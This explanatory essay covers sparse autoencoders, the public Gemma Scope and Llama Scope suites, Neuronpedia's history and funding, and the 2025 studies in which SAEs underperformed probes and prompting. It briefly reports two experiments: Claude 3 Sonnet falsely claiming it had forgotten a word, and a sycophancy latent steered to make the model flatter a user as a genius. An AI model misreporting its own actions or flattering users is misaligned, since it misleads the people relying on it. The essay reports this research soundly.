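# Sunk investment in shared interpretability tools and the search for new uses of sparse autoencoders

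## Sparse autoencoders, shared suites and sunk costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal signals of a larger one into parts people can label. One part might respond to legal language, another to text in Korean. The larger network is usually a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs in the hope of predicting and controlling what they do.

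Between 2023 and 2025, laboratories and non-profits trained large public collections of SAEs, called suites, usually one for each family of models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the company's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama. Anyone can browse the contents on the website Neuronpedia. Early in 2025, SAEs did badly on several practical tests, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on them. The suites remained free to download, and researchers kept proposing uses for them. They may have done so because of the investment already made, or because the tools deserved more use.

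### Why single neurons are hard to read

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Activations change with the input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. Most interpretability researchers prefer to picture a list of n activations as a point in n-dimensional space.

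A researcher with access to a model can record, silence or stimulate every neuron, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain, but it is hard to work out what the activations mean. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same is true of attention heads, the larger components that move information between tokens.

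The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, which are good enough if few features are active at once. Each neuron then takes part in representing many features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built tiny networks that showed superposition and had polysemantic neurons. They expected superposition to occur in real models too, but were much less sure that the detailed geometry would carry over.

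If the hypothesis holds, the things worth reading are directions, and nobody has a list of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a way of guessing that list. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the vector of n activations. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies σ, a function that sets most of the entries to zero. The result, f(x), is a list of M numbers, with M much larger than n. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the matching number in f(x) and adds the results to produce x̂, an approximation of x.

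Each of the M entries is called a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose that word over the older "feature" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts that the language model may hold. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), in which Anthropic applied SAEs to its Claude 3 Sonnet model, uses "feature" for an SAE's entries as well.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

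$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their copy. The second counts the nonzero latents, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, an SAE with more latents than activations could copy x perfectly and reveal nothing about it. Earlier SAEs, including those of Templeton and colleagues, penalized the size of the active latents instead of their number, which also made the latents' values too small.

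As a toy example, suppose a model has only two activations, and an SAE with four latents has learned the directions below. The labels are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and both constants are zero. As in Gemma Scope, σ is JumpReLU, which leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The threshold is 5 for every latent, and the input is x = (3, 4.5).

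| Latent | Label | Direction | Score | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | (1, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | cooking | (0, 1) | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | French cooking | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | sport | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.3 | 0 |

Only latent 3 remains active. The decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). This differs from the true activations by 0.24 and 0.18, giving a squared error of 0.09. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19.

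Real SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, so suppose instead that the thresholds let through latents 1 and 2 and block latent 3. The copy is now exact, (3, 4.5), but two latents are active and the loss is 0.20. Training would therefore slightly favour "French cooking" over "France" plus "cooking". If λ were 0.05, the preference would flip, with a loss of 0.14 for "French cooking" and 0.10 for the pair. The concepts an SAE appears to find therefore depend in part on the researcher's choice of λ. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the same pressure leads large SAEs to learn common combinations of concepts instead of new ones.

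After training, someone has to work out what each latent responds to. The standard procedure is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. A language model often does this step and writes the label. There is no ground truth to check the label against. Templeton and colleagues concede that their loss is only a proxy for interpretability, which was their actual goal.

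### Transcoders, linear probes and steering

An SAE reconstructs its input vector. A transcoder also uses sparse latents, but it is trained to predict a model layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents can then stand in for the layer's own computation, so researchers use them to trace how one latent affects another. A cross-layer transcoder does this over several layers.

A linear probe is much simpler. The researcher gathers examples with and without some property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups by a weighted sum of the activations. A probe detects only the concept its maker chose beforehand, and each new concept needs its own labelled data. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the SAE approach, which first splits the model into pieces and then leaves people to work out what they mean.

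Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. The direction may come from labelled examples or from an SAE latent. In one experiment by Templeton and colleagues, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude 3 Sonnet normally replied that the phrase was old. When the researchers held a latent for sycophantic praise at five times its usual maximum, the model called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius.

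### What researchers hoped for

The most ambitious hope was for a complete list of the concepts in a model, with a separate latent for each. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe this as "a unique and complete list of atomic features". Safety researchers in particular wanted such a list so that they could check every item for danger, including items nobody had thought to look for. The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* identifies this strategy in *Toy Models of Superposition* and other writing, and argues that the strong version of the idea behind it is probably false.

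Some of the method's developers were cautious early on. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 34 million latents but thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They estimated that finding the rest would take far more computing power than training the model had. They also said they had shown only that many features seemed plausibly useful for safety, not that any were.

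Leask and colleagues then tested the idea of the inventory directly. They moved latents from a large SAE into a smaller one and found that some carried information the smaller one had missed, so the smaller inventory was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", much as "French cooking" does in the toy case. This is good evidence against treating latents as the indivisible units of a model's thought. It is weaker evidence against using them as rough tools, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to pick whatever size of SAE suits the task.

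The other hope was that an SAE might find concepts nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe is built to detect a concept chosen in advance. Templeton and colleagues give an example. They told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which the model cannot do, and it replied that it had. They noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they increased its activation, the model answered that it could not forget the word and gave it. They say they might not have predicted that latent in advance. They also recall a dispute over a network that had learned the board game Othello. Researchers had first looked for representations of black and white pieces, but the network turned out to represent the current player's pieces and the opponent's.

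Templeton and colleagues also argued that training an SAE is "a one-time cost that produces millions of features", after which finding a relevant one usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts. Probes and steering vectors could need a new dataset for every concept. To test the advantage of SAEs, they built some probes from the same few examples they had used to pick out latents. The probes were harder to interpret than the latents and mostly worse for steering. It is hard to train a good probe on so few examples, though, and they left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

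### Sunk costs, marginal costs and public goods

A sunk cost is spending that nobody can recover. Someone who buys a non-refundable concert ticket and then wakes up with a fever has lost the money whether they go or stay at home. They should choose whichever evening would be better, regardless of the ticket's price.

Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more use, excluding what has already been spent. A bus already running its route with empty seats can carry one more passenger for almost nothing, even though the bus was expensive to buy.

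A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that nobody is excluded from using. For example, one pedestrian's use of a street light leaves no less light for the next, and people who pay no local taxes benefit from it too.

A published suite of SAEs has something of all three. The computing used to train it cannot be recovered. Lieberum and colleagues stress that SAEs, unlike probes and steering vectors, can be very expensive to train, and give this as a reason for releasing theirs. Once the files are online under a permissive licence, a student can download them without reducing anyone else's access, and the marginal cost of a project is mostly the student's time plus a modest amount of computing.

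Suppose a suite cost 1,000 units to train, and a project that uses it costs 5, while the same project with a linear probe costs 3 and works equally well. The 1,000 is spent either way, so the probe is the better choice, and choosing the suite because so much went into it would be an error. If collecting labelled data raised the probe's cost to 8, the suite would be the better choice. Someone who read only the finished paper could not tell whether the suite was chosen because of its training cost or because it cost less to use.

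### The question

A large public investment in a method's tools might well lead researchers to look for new uses for the method after it disappoints. That search could still benefit the field if the tools take little effort to use and suit the new purpose.

The first half is a hypothesis about researchers' motives and choices, and the reuse of a suite is not enough to prove it. People may reuse SAEs because the files are free and convenient, or because they believe, on the merits, that the critics went too far. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, calls the turn against the method an overcorrection. Many users never paid for a suite, so any sunk cost of their own is the months they spent learning the method.

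Direct statements about motive are rare, and the few that exist are mixed. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, researchers who had compared SAEs with other methods admitted that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but they published the negative result anyway. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in March 2025 that they tested whether SAEs worked because they and much of the field had put a lot of energy into them. They compared SAEs with a baseline, the established method for the job, on a downstream task, meaning one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. When the SAEs did worse, the team speculated that the field had over-invested in them, and it cut back its own work on them.

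Discovering unknown concepts is not an entirely new use for SAEs. In 2024, before a run of negative results, Templeton and colleagues listed the discovery of unforeseen abstractions among the advantages of SAEs. After those results, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Position* that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on concepts people already know but especially strong ones for discovering concepts they do not. A researcher could reach that position by returning to one of the original hopes for SAEs, without considering what anyone had spent, although its timing can make it look like an attempt to find a use for an existing method.

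## How the suites and Neuronpedia were built, 2023 to 2024

Neuronpedia is older than the large suites, and it first covered neurons rather than sparse autoencoders. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the site's first contents came from Neuroscope, a collection of neuron data by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and from data and code released by OpenAI's Superalignment initiative, which worked on controlling very capable AI systems.

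### The neuron game

OpenAI's code had GPT-4 guess what each neuron responded to. Lin thought the guesses were not very good and tried to get better ones from the public through a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players saw texts that activated a neuron and typed an explanation of what the texts had in common. A language model then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of the known texts, and the score was higher when the predictions were closer to the real activations. Lin hoped to use the results to train models that could explain neurons accurately by themselves.

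Players sent in more than 10,000 explanations, and by Lin's count half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In an earlier progress note, he put the number of explanations at about 20,000. The score was only a rough measure, though. If a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour, as in "blue cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word cat" could still score higher than the correct one.

Lin raised some of his money through Manifund, a website where donors fund proposed projects. One donor doubted that naming neurons would do much for AI safety. Lin replied that researchers who found the neurons for violent actions might be able to weaken them. He accepted that whether single neurons were the right thing to look at was a larger question, and he put it high on his to-do list. By the game's public launch he had added a few thousand latents from early SAEs that Cunningham and two co-authors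 had trained.

### From neurons to SAEs

Early in 2024 Lin dropped the game. He had begun working with Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained and published SAEs for GPT-2 Small. They uploaded Bloom's SAEs to Neuronpedia, which gave the site about 295,000 dashboards, each a page showing the texts that most strongly activate one latent. The site also hosted directions that OpenAI had found in the same model.

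Lin later wrote that the game was "catering to one facet of a specific research question", and he wanted to serve more researchers with a wider range of interests. In his funding application he called the change a "significant pivot". Neuronpedia had therefore abandoned one method, crowdsourced explanations of neurons, before it began to focus on SAEs.

Lin's decision to drop the game counts against the idea that people who have built something for a method will always cling to it. He had spent months on the game while doing all the coding, design and fundraising himself, and he gave it up within a year. But he lost fairly little by leaving. The database, search tools and servers worked for latents as well as neurons, and Lin told funders that what he had already built was helping him move much faster on the new plan. He was also moving to a method that more and more researchers wanted to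 use. Giving up SAEs with no popular successor in sight would have been a harder test of his willingness to leave a method he had built for.

Lin's application also described SAEs as a new technique whose results might vary with many factors, and it proposed tools for comparing the quality of different SAEs. The first risk he listed was too little feedback. He wanted people to tell him quickly and bluntly when a feature of the site was useless so that he could scrap it.

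### Who paid for Neuronpedia

Lin's first funding was a $2,500 retroactive grant, a payment for work already done, from Austin Chen of Manifund in 2023. Chen guessed that the demo had taken three or four weeks of engineering, worth $10,000 to $20,000 on the market. He admired the website but had little idea whether it would help technical AI safety research. Lin then won a grant from a funder he called EV, apparently the charity Effective Ventures, so he reduced his Manifund request by $25,000.

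By 9 February 2024 Lin had spent all of this and was paying the bills himself. He asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year, as follows:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 a month |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month |
| Rent, insurance and other living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month |

These items add up to between $222,000 and $270,000 a year. Most of the money would have gone to one person's living costs and taxes, and at most $60,000 to servers. Lin described the request as close to the minimum and said $500,000 would be ideal. GPT-2 Small could run on ordinary processors, but even the largest version of GPT-2 would need graphics processors, which cost far more.

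The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, then agreed to pay for a year. Lin had also applied for one of OpenAI's Superalignment grants. He later thanked OpenAI's Superalignment team and the fund AISTOF for supporting Neuronpedia, but did not say how much AISTOF gave or whether the OpenAI team, which provided data and code, also gave money.

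Neuronpedia's parent organisation, Decode Research, received a larger grant recommendation in the second half of 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $133,000 for Decode from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which was less than 1% of the roughly $19 million recommended in the round. The money was for general support, so Decode could spend it on work other than SAEs, whereas Lin's February application had been specifically for SAE tools.

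In their funding application for the research project *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom say that projects associated with Bloom, a co-founder of Decode, had received more than $500,000 through Decode and Neuronpedia by around the same time. The three grants with known amounts total $160,500, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund is the most likely source of a good part of it.

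Decode also maintains SAELens, a software library Bloom wrote for working with SAEs. It asks for support for the library and the website together on its donation page, *Decode*. A student could thus get the software and the dashboards from the same small group, and from August 2024 could use both with far more SAEs.

### What Gemma Scope contains

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope that month. It covers every layer of two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and a few layers of Gemma 2 27B. The number before the "B" is the model's approximate parameter count in billions.

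Lieberum and colleagues placed SAEs at three points in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the part of the layer that processes each token separately), and the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to and passes on).

The smaller model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42. At each point the team trained SAEs in two sizes, which accounts for the more than 400 SAEs in the main release:

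$$(26 + 42)\ \text{layers} \times 3\ \text{points} \times 2\ \text{sizes} = 408$$

These 408 SAEs hold about 25 million latents. Six much bigger SAEs, with about a million latents each, add another 6 million, and three for the 27B model add some 400,000. The total is more than 30 million, though Lieberum and colleagues warn that many latents probably overlap. They also trained several versions of each SAE with different sparsity penalties (the λ in the loss above), which brings the release to more than 2,000 SAEs.

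The SAEs have a standard open licence, CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone use, change and share them, even commercially, if they credit the source. The Gemma 2 models come under a separate licence that Google wrote.

The team also tested whether the suite would work on chat models. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations, and most of Gemma Scope's SAEs had been trained only on base models. The researchers ran the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, replaced its activations with an SAE's copy of them, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Predictions worsened only slightly more with SAEs trained on the base model than with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base-model SAEs compared less well on a second measure, how much of the variation in the activations the copy missed. Still, the result meant that people could study a chat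 model without training a second full suite.

Bloom, Lin and their colleague Curt Tigges made an interactive demo of Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia, with dashboards and teaching materials, so Google DeepMind did not have to build its own website for browsing the latents. By the end of March 2025 Neuronpedia held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million latents or other concepts and more than 50 million explanations, compared with the 10,000 or 20,000 explanations that players of the neuron game had written.

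### What Gemma Scope cost

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

Training a single SAE does not take an especially large amount of compute. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, the team could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's AI chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 2 million batches, or roughly a day. The suite was a large project because the team trained more than 2,000 SAEs of various sizes. They also had to run Gemma 2 to produce the activations the SAEs learn from.

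They saved those activations to disk, about 20 pebibytes of them. A pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes, and a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes, or roughly the capacity of a laptop's hard drive. The size follows from simple multiplication. For each token, one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B produces 3,584 numbers, and the team stored each number in 4 bytes. For 8 billion tokens this gives

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes} \approx 104\ \text{tebibytes}$$

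Lieberum and colleagues round this to about 100 tebibytes. Gemma 2 9B has 126 such points (three in each of 42 layers), for a total of nearly 13 pebibytes. Adding the smaller model brings their figure to about 17 pebibytes. The rest came from the 27B model, the SAEs that needed 16 billion tokens, and a generous reserve.

### Why the team stored the activations

The alternative was to run Gemma 2 again each time and pass the activations to the SAE in training without saving them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once.

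Suppose that producing the activations for one point takes 10 units of resources and storing them takes 1. A researcher who trains five SAEs on that point, one after another, would use 50 units by producing the activations each time, or 11 by producing them once and storing them. The saving grows with each additional SAE, and the team expected to train many because they wanted to try different sparsity penalties and retrain whenever they liked.

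Lieberum and colleagues could have trained the five SAEs side by side on a single run of Gemma 2, without saving activations to disk, if they had known all the right settings in advance. They say that knowing the settings, or being short of disk space or fast disks, would favour producing activations as needed.

Reading activations from disk was also a problem, because SAEs are so small that they process data very quickly. The activations for a batch of 4,096 tokens from Gemma 2 9B take up about 59 MB, so an SAE that processes one batch every 45 milliseconds needs 1.3 GB a second. The team often trained several SAEs on the same activations, so it built servers that read the data once and sent it to all the training runs. A run that fell behind could fetch the batches it had missed.

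Most of this work would be hard for a university group to repeat, but outsiders could download the trained SAEs without handling the 20 pebibytes of data.

### Llama Scope and the closed suites

In October 2024 a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai released *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 256 SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The suite covers four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, with two sizes at each position. Three of the positions match those in Gemma Scope. The fourth is for transcoders, so a quarter of the 256 are, strictly speaking, transcoders rather than SAEs. Gemma Scope also has transcoders, but only for its smallest model.

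Zhengfu He and colleagues wanted to reduce "the need for redundant SAE training". If ten groups want to study Llama, one can train the SAEs and the other nine can download them. They also hoped that a shared suite would give researchers a common language, because two groups using the same SAEs can refer to the same latents. They released their training and visualisation software, and trained the SAEs on a public text collection, whereas Google's training text was private.

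Lieberum and colleagues had found that switching from 4-byte to 2-byte numbers made almost no difference when people used the SAEs in the first suite. Zhengfu He and colleagues cited this result when they chose the 2-byte format for the second suite's activations and calculations.

They also compared their suite with the SAEs that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained on their own closed models:

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Anthropic | OpenAI |
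|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Can outsiders download the model? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Layers covered | All | All | One, in the middle | One, five-sixths of the way through |
| Latents per SAE | 16,000 to 1 million | 32,000 or 128,000 | 1, 4 or 34 million | 128,000, 1 million or 16 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI trained the largest SAEs, on the most capable models. But outsiders could not run those models, so they could not test what the latents did inside them. The open suites had smaller SAEs but covered every layer.

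### Why the builders thought suites were needed

The builders of the two suites and the website gave similar reasons for making them. Lin argued in his application that the growing volume of data would shut out researchers without good infrastructure or engineers to help them. He compared Neuronpedia to biologists' shared databases of genes and proteins.

Lieberum and colleagues thought the cost of training SAEs limited what people outside industry could attempt. Researchers had done good work on small models, but on larger ones they had mostly trained SAEs on the residual stream at a single layer, and often on closed models.

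SAEs at a single layer are enough to list what a model represents at that point. Circuit analysis, which traces how the parts of a model work together to produce an answer, needs SAEs at every layer. For example, someone who wants to know how Gemma adds two numbers has to follow the calculation from layer to layer. This is why Lieberum and colleagues trained a complete suite.

The finished SAEs were cheap to use. In the application that mentions Decode's funding, Clarke and colleagues proposed to study latents that tend to be active together. They had worked on Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small and planned to extend the study to larger models using Gemma Scope. Their smallest budget was $6,400 for one month, of which $6,000 was pay for two researchers and $400 was for rented computing.

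The builders regarded SAEs as unproven. Lieberum and colleagues called them "still an immature technique" and said researchers needed to check whether the approach was sound, learn how to measure an SAE's quality, and find out how to apply SAEs to real tasks. Bloom compared SAEs to a microscope that its makers were still perfecting, so that researchers could not yet tell which parts of the image were real and which were scratches on the lens. He and Google DeepMind were releasing tools partly so that other people could find the flaws in SAEs.

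### The 2024 list of open problems

Gemma Scope came with a list of 25 open problems that the suite might help researchers solve. Neel Nanda, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, wrote it. The problems fall into six groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding SAEs | 5 | Why do latents split in larger SAEs? How much do SAEs miss? |
| Practical tasks, compared with fair baselines | 4 | Detecting or fixing jailbreaks; comparing SAE latents with steering vectors |
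| Red-teaming SAEs | 5 | Do SAEs find a model's true concepts? Do they invent false combinations? |
| Circuit analysis | 3 | How does Gemma 2 2B add numbers? |
| Existing questions about models | 5 | What does further training change? What happens during a chain of thought? |
| Improving SAEs | 3 | Can SAEs be stored in a more compact form? |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Red-teaming means attacking something to find its weaknesses.

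Thirteen of the 25 problems are about how SAEs behave, whether to trust them and how to improve them. Another eight use SAEs to study how language models work. Only four are practical tasks, and in the heading above them Google DeepMind asked for comparison with fair baselines, the kind of test that SAEs failed several months later, in 2025.

The list also helps to date later proposals. Uses on the list, such as analysing circuits or studying what further training does to a model, were already planned in August 2024, so nobody can have invented them after the bad results to justify the suites. All 25 problems concern language models or SAEs themselves, and none involves using an SAE to learn about the outside world, such as by finding patterns in a large collection of documents.

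## The negative results of early 2025

Google DeepMind's 2024 list of practical tasks included detecting jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues on the company's interpretability team later studied a similar task, asking whether SAEs could help detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguised a request with a jailbreak. Seven of the eight authors had also worked on Gemma Scope, so they were testing their own tools. When they published in March 2025, teams at MIT and Stanford had already reported disappointing results on probing and steering.

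### Detecting harmful requests

A linear probe is the usual tool for this job. At the layer the team chose, a probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B can use all 3,584 activations, so it can easily learn accidental patterns in the training data. For example, if the harmful requests in the training set often end in a bracket and the harmless ones do not, the probe may learn to detect brackets.

Smith and colleagues thought a probe built on SAE latents would be less prone to this. They expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, each represented by one latent or a small group of latents. A classifier limited to a handful of latents would then have to rely on those concepts. They compared each latent's average activation on harmful and harmless prompts, kept the k latents with the largest differences, and trained a classifier on those alone.

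The training set had 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests used jailbreaks, and some examples put a harmful text inside a harmless task, such as counting its words. The main test used 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and tasks absent from training.

The team scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted set. A single latent could not fit the training set. About 20 latents together fitted it and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the shifted set, where the team had expected them to outperform the probe.

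The researchers worried that they had been unfair to SAEs, because Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, not on real conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations (x̂ in the equations above) to check whether it had lost important information. Using the reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered the probe's AUROC by about 0.002 on prompts like the training data and by 0.048 on the shifted set, or 0.039 with the SAEs whose training included chat data. The information the SAEs discarded therefore mattered mainly on prompts unlike the training data.

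The linear probe's near-perfect score limits what the study can show, because an SAE probe could at best have tied it. Smith and colleagues said they would have found a close second place encouraging if the SAE probe had worked in a different way. They also pointed out that SAEs had helped the linear probe, since the researchers had used SAE latents to find and remove formatting quirks in the data before the final comparison.

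The team could not say why the SAEs had performed worse, but guessed that there were several causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may also have lacked some of the right latents, which better training might fix.

### Probing in difficult conditions

One task is a narrow basis for judging a method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. They worked with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope, then repeated their core experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama Scope. These were the researchers who had admitted hoping that SAEs would win, and they looked for conditions that would favour them:

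| Condition | How the researchers created it |
|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of the examples had the property |
| Wrong labels | They flipped up to half of the labels at random |
| Shifted test data | They altered the test prompts of eight tasks, for example by translating them |

The researchers compared SAE probes with five established methods, including logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), nearest neighbours and small neural networks. A sixth method could win by luck, so they tested whether a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an option. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

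Suppose the best established method scores 0.90 on the validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.91. The practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the test scores are 0.89 for the established method and 0.88 for the SAE probe, having the SAE probe as an option has lowered the practitioner's test score by 0.01.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. In harder conditions it picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but average performance still did not improve. Validation data cannot be used to choose a probe when its labels are wrong or when the test data differ from it, so in those two conditions the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with wrong labels and often worse when the test data differed.

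One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A Gemma Scope latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. Although its label described mentions of living rooms, the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, which suggests it represented something closer to an English expression than to the idea of a living room.

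Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why their own results differed. The Anthropic team had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When they switched to Anthropic's approach, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the SAE probes now used the whole prompt, while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they added a non-SAE probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

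The researchers also checked whether SAEs were getting better at this. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. They conceded that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a list of the model's true concepts might help a probe only slightly.

### Steering and concept detection

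*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both steering and detection. It used four Gemma Scope SAEs, two for Gemma 2 2B and two for Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each drawn from the labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote passages that expressed each concept, and Gemma supplied passages that did not. Methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept.

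Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent and the data for 500 concepts less than $5. Templeton and colleagues had argued for SAEs partly because probes and steering vectors might need a new dataset for every concept. Those methods still need the datasets, but a language model can write them cheaply as long as someone can name the concept.

For the steering test, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

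$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer about French cooking that ignores the question scores 0.

The averages over the four SAEs' layers were as follows.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
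| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present or, for steering, telling Gemma to include it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the model's parameters. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

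The SAEs did much worse at detecting concepts than a method that only counts words. Much of that failure came from the labels used to choose a latent for each concept. When Wu and colleagues chose the latents using the training examples instead, the SAEs' score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about level with counting words.

A wrong label lowers only the SAE's score. Suppose Neuronpedia labels a latent "French cooking" when it responds to recipes of any kind. GPT-4o mini writes passages about French cooking, and a probe trained on them learns to detect French cooking. The latent loses points because it also responds to Italian recipes. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explained the SAEs' poor results.

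Choosing latents with labelled examples did not improve steering, but SAEs were not the worst method for it. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, scored only 0.098 when the researchers steered with its direction. Prompting did best, and among the methods that steer by changing activations along one direction, only ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning. The steering results therefore count against most similar methods as well as SAEs.

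### The replies to AxBench

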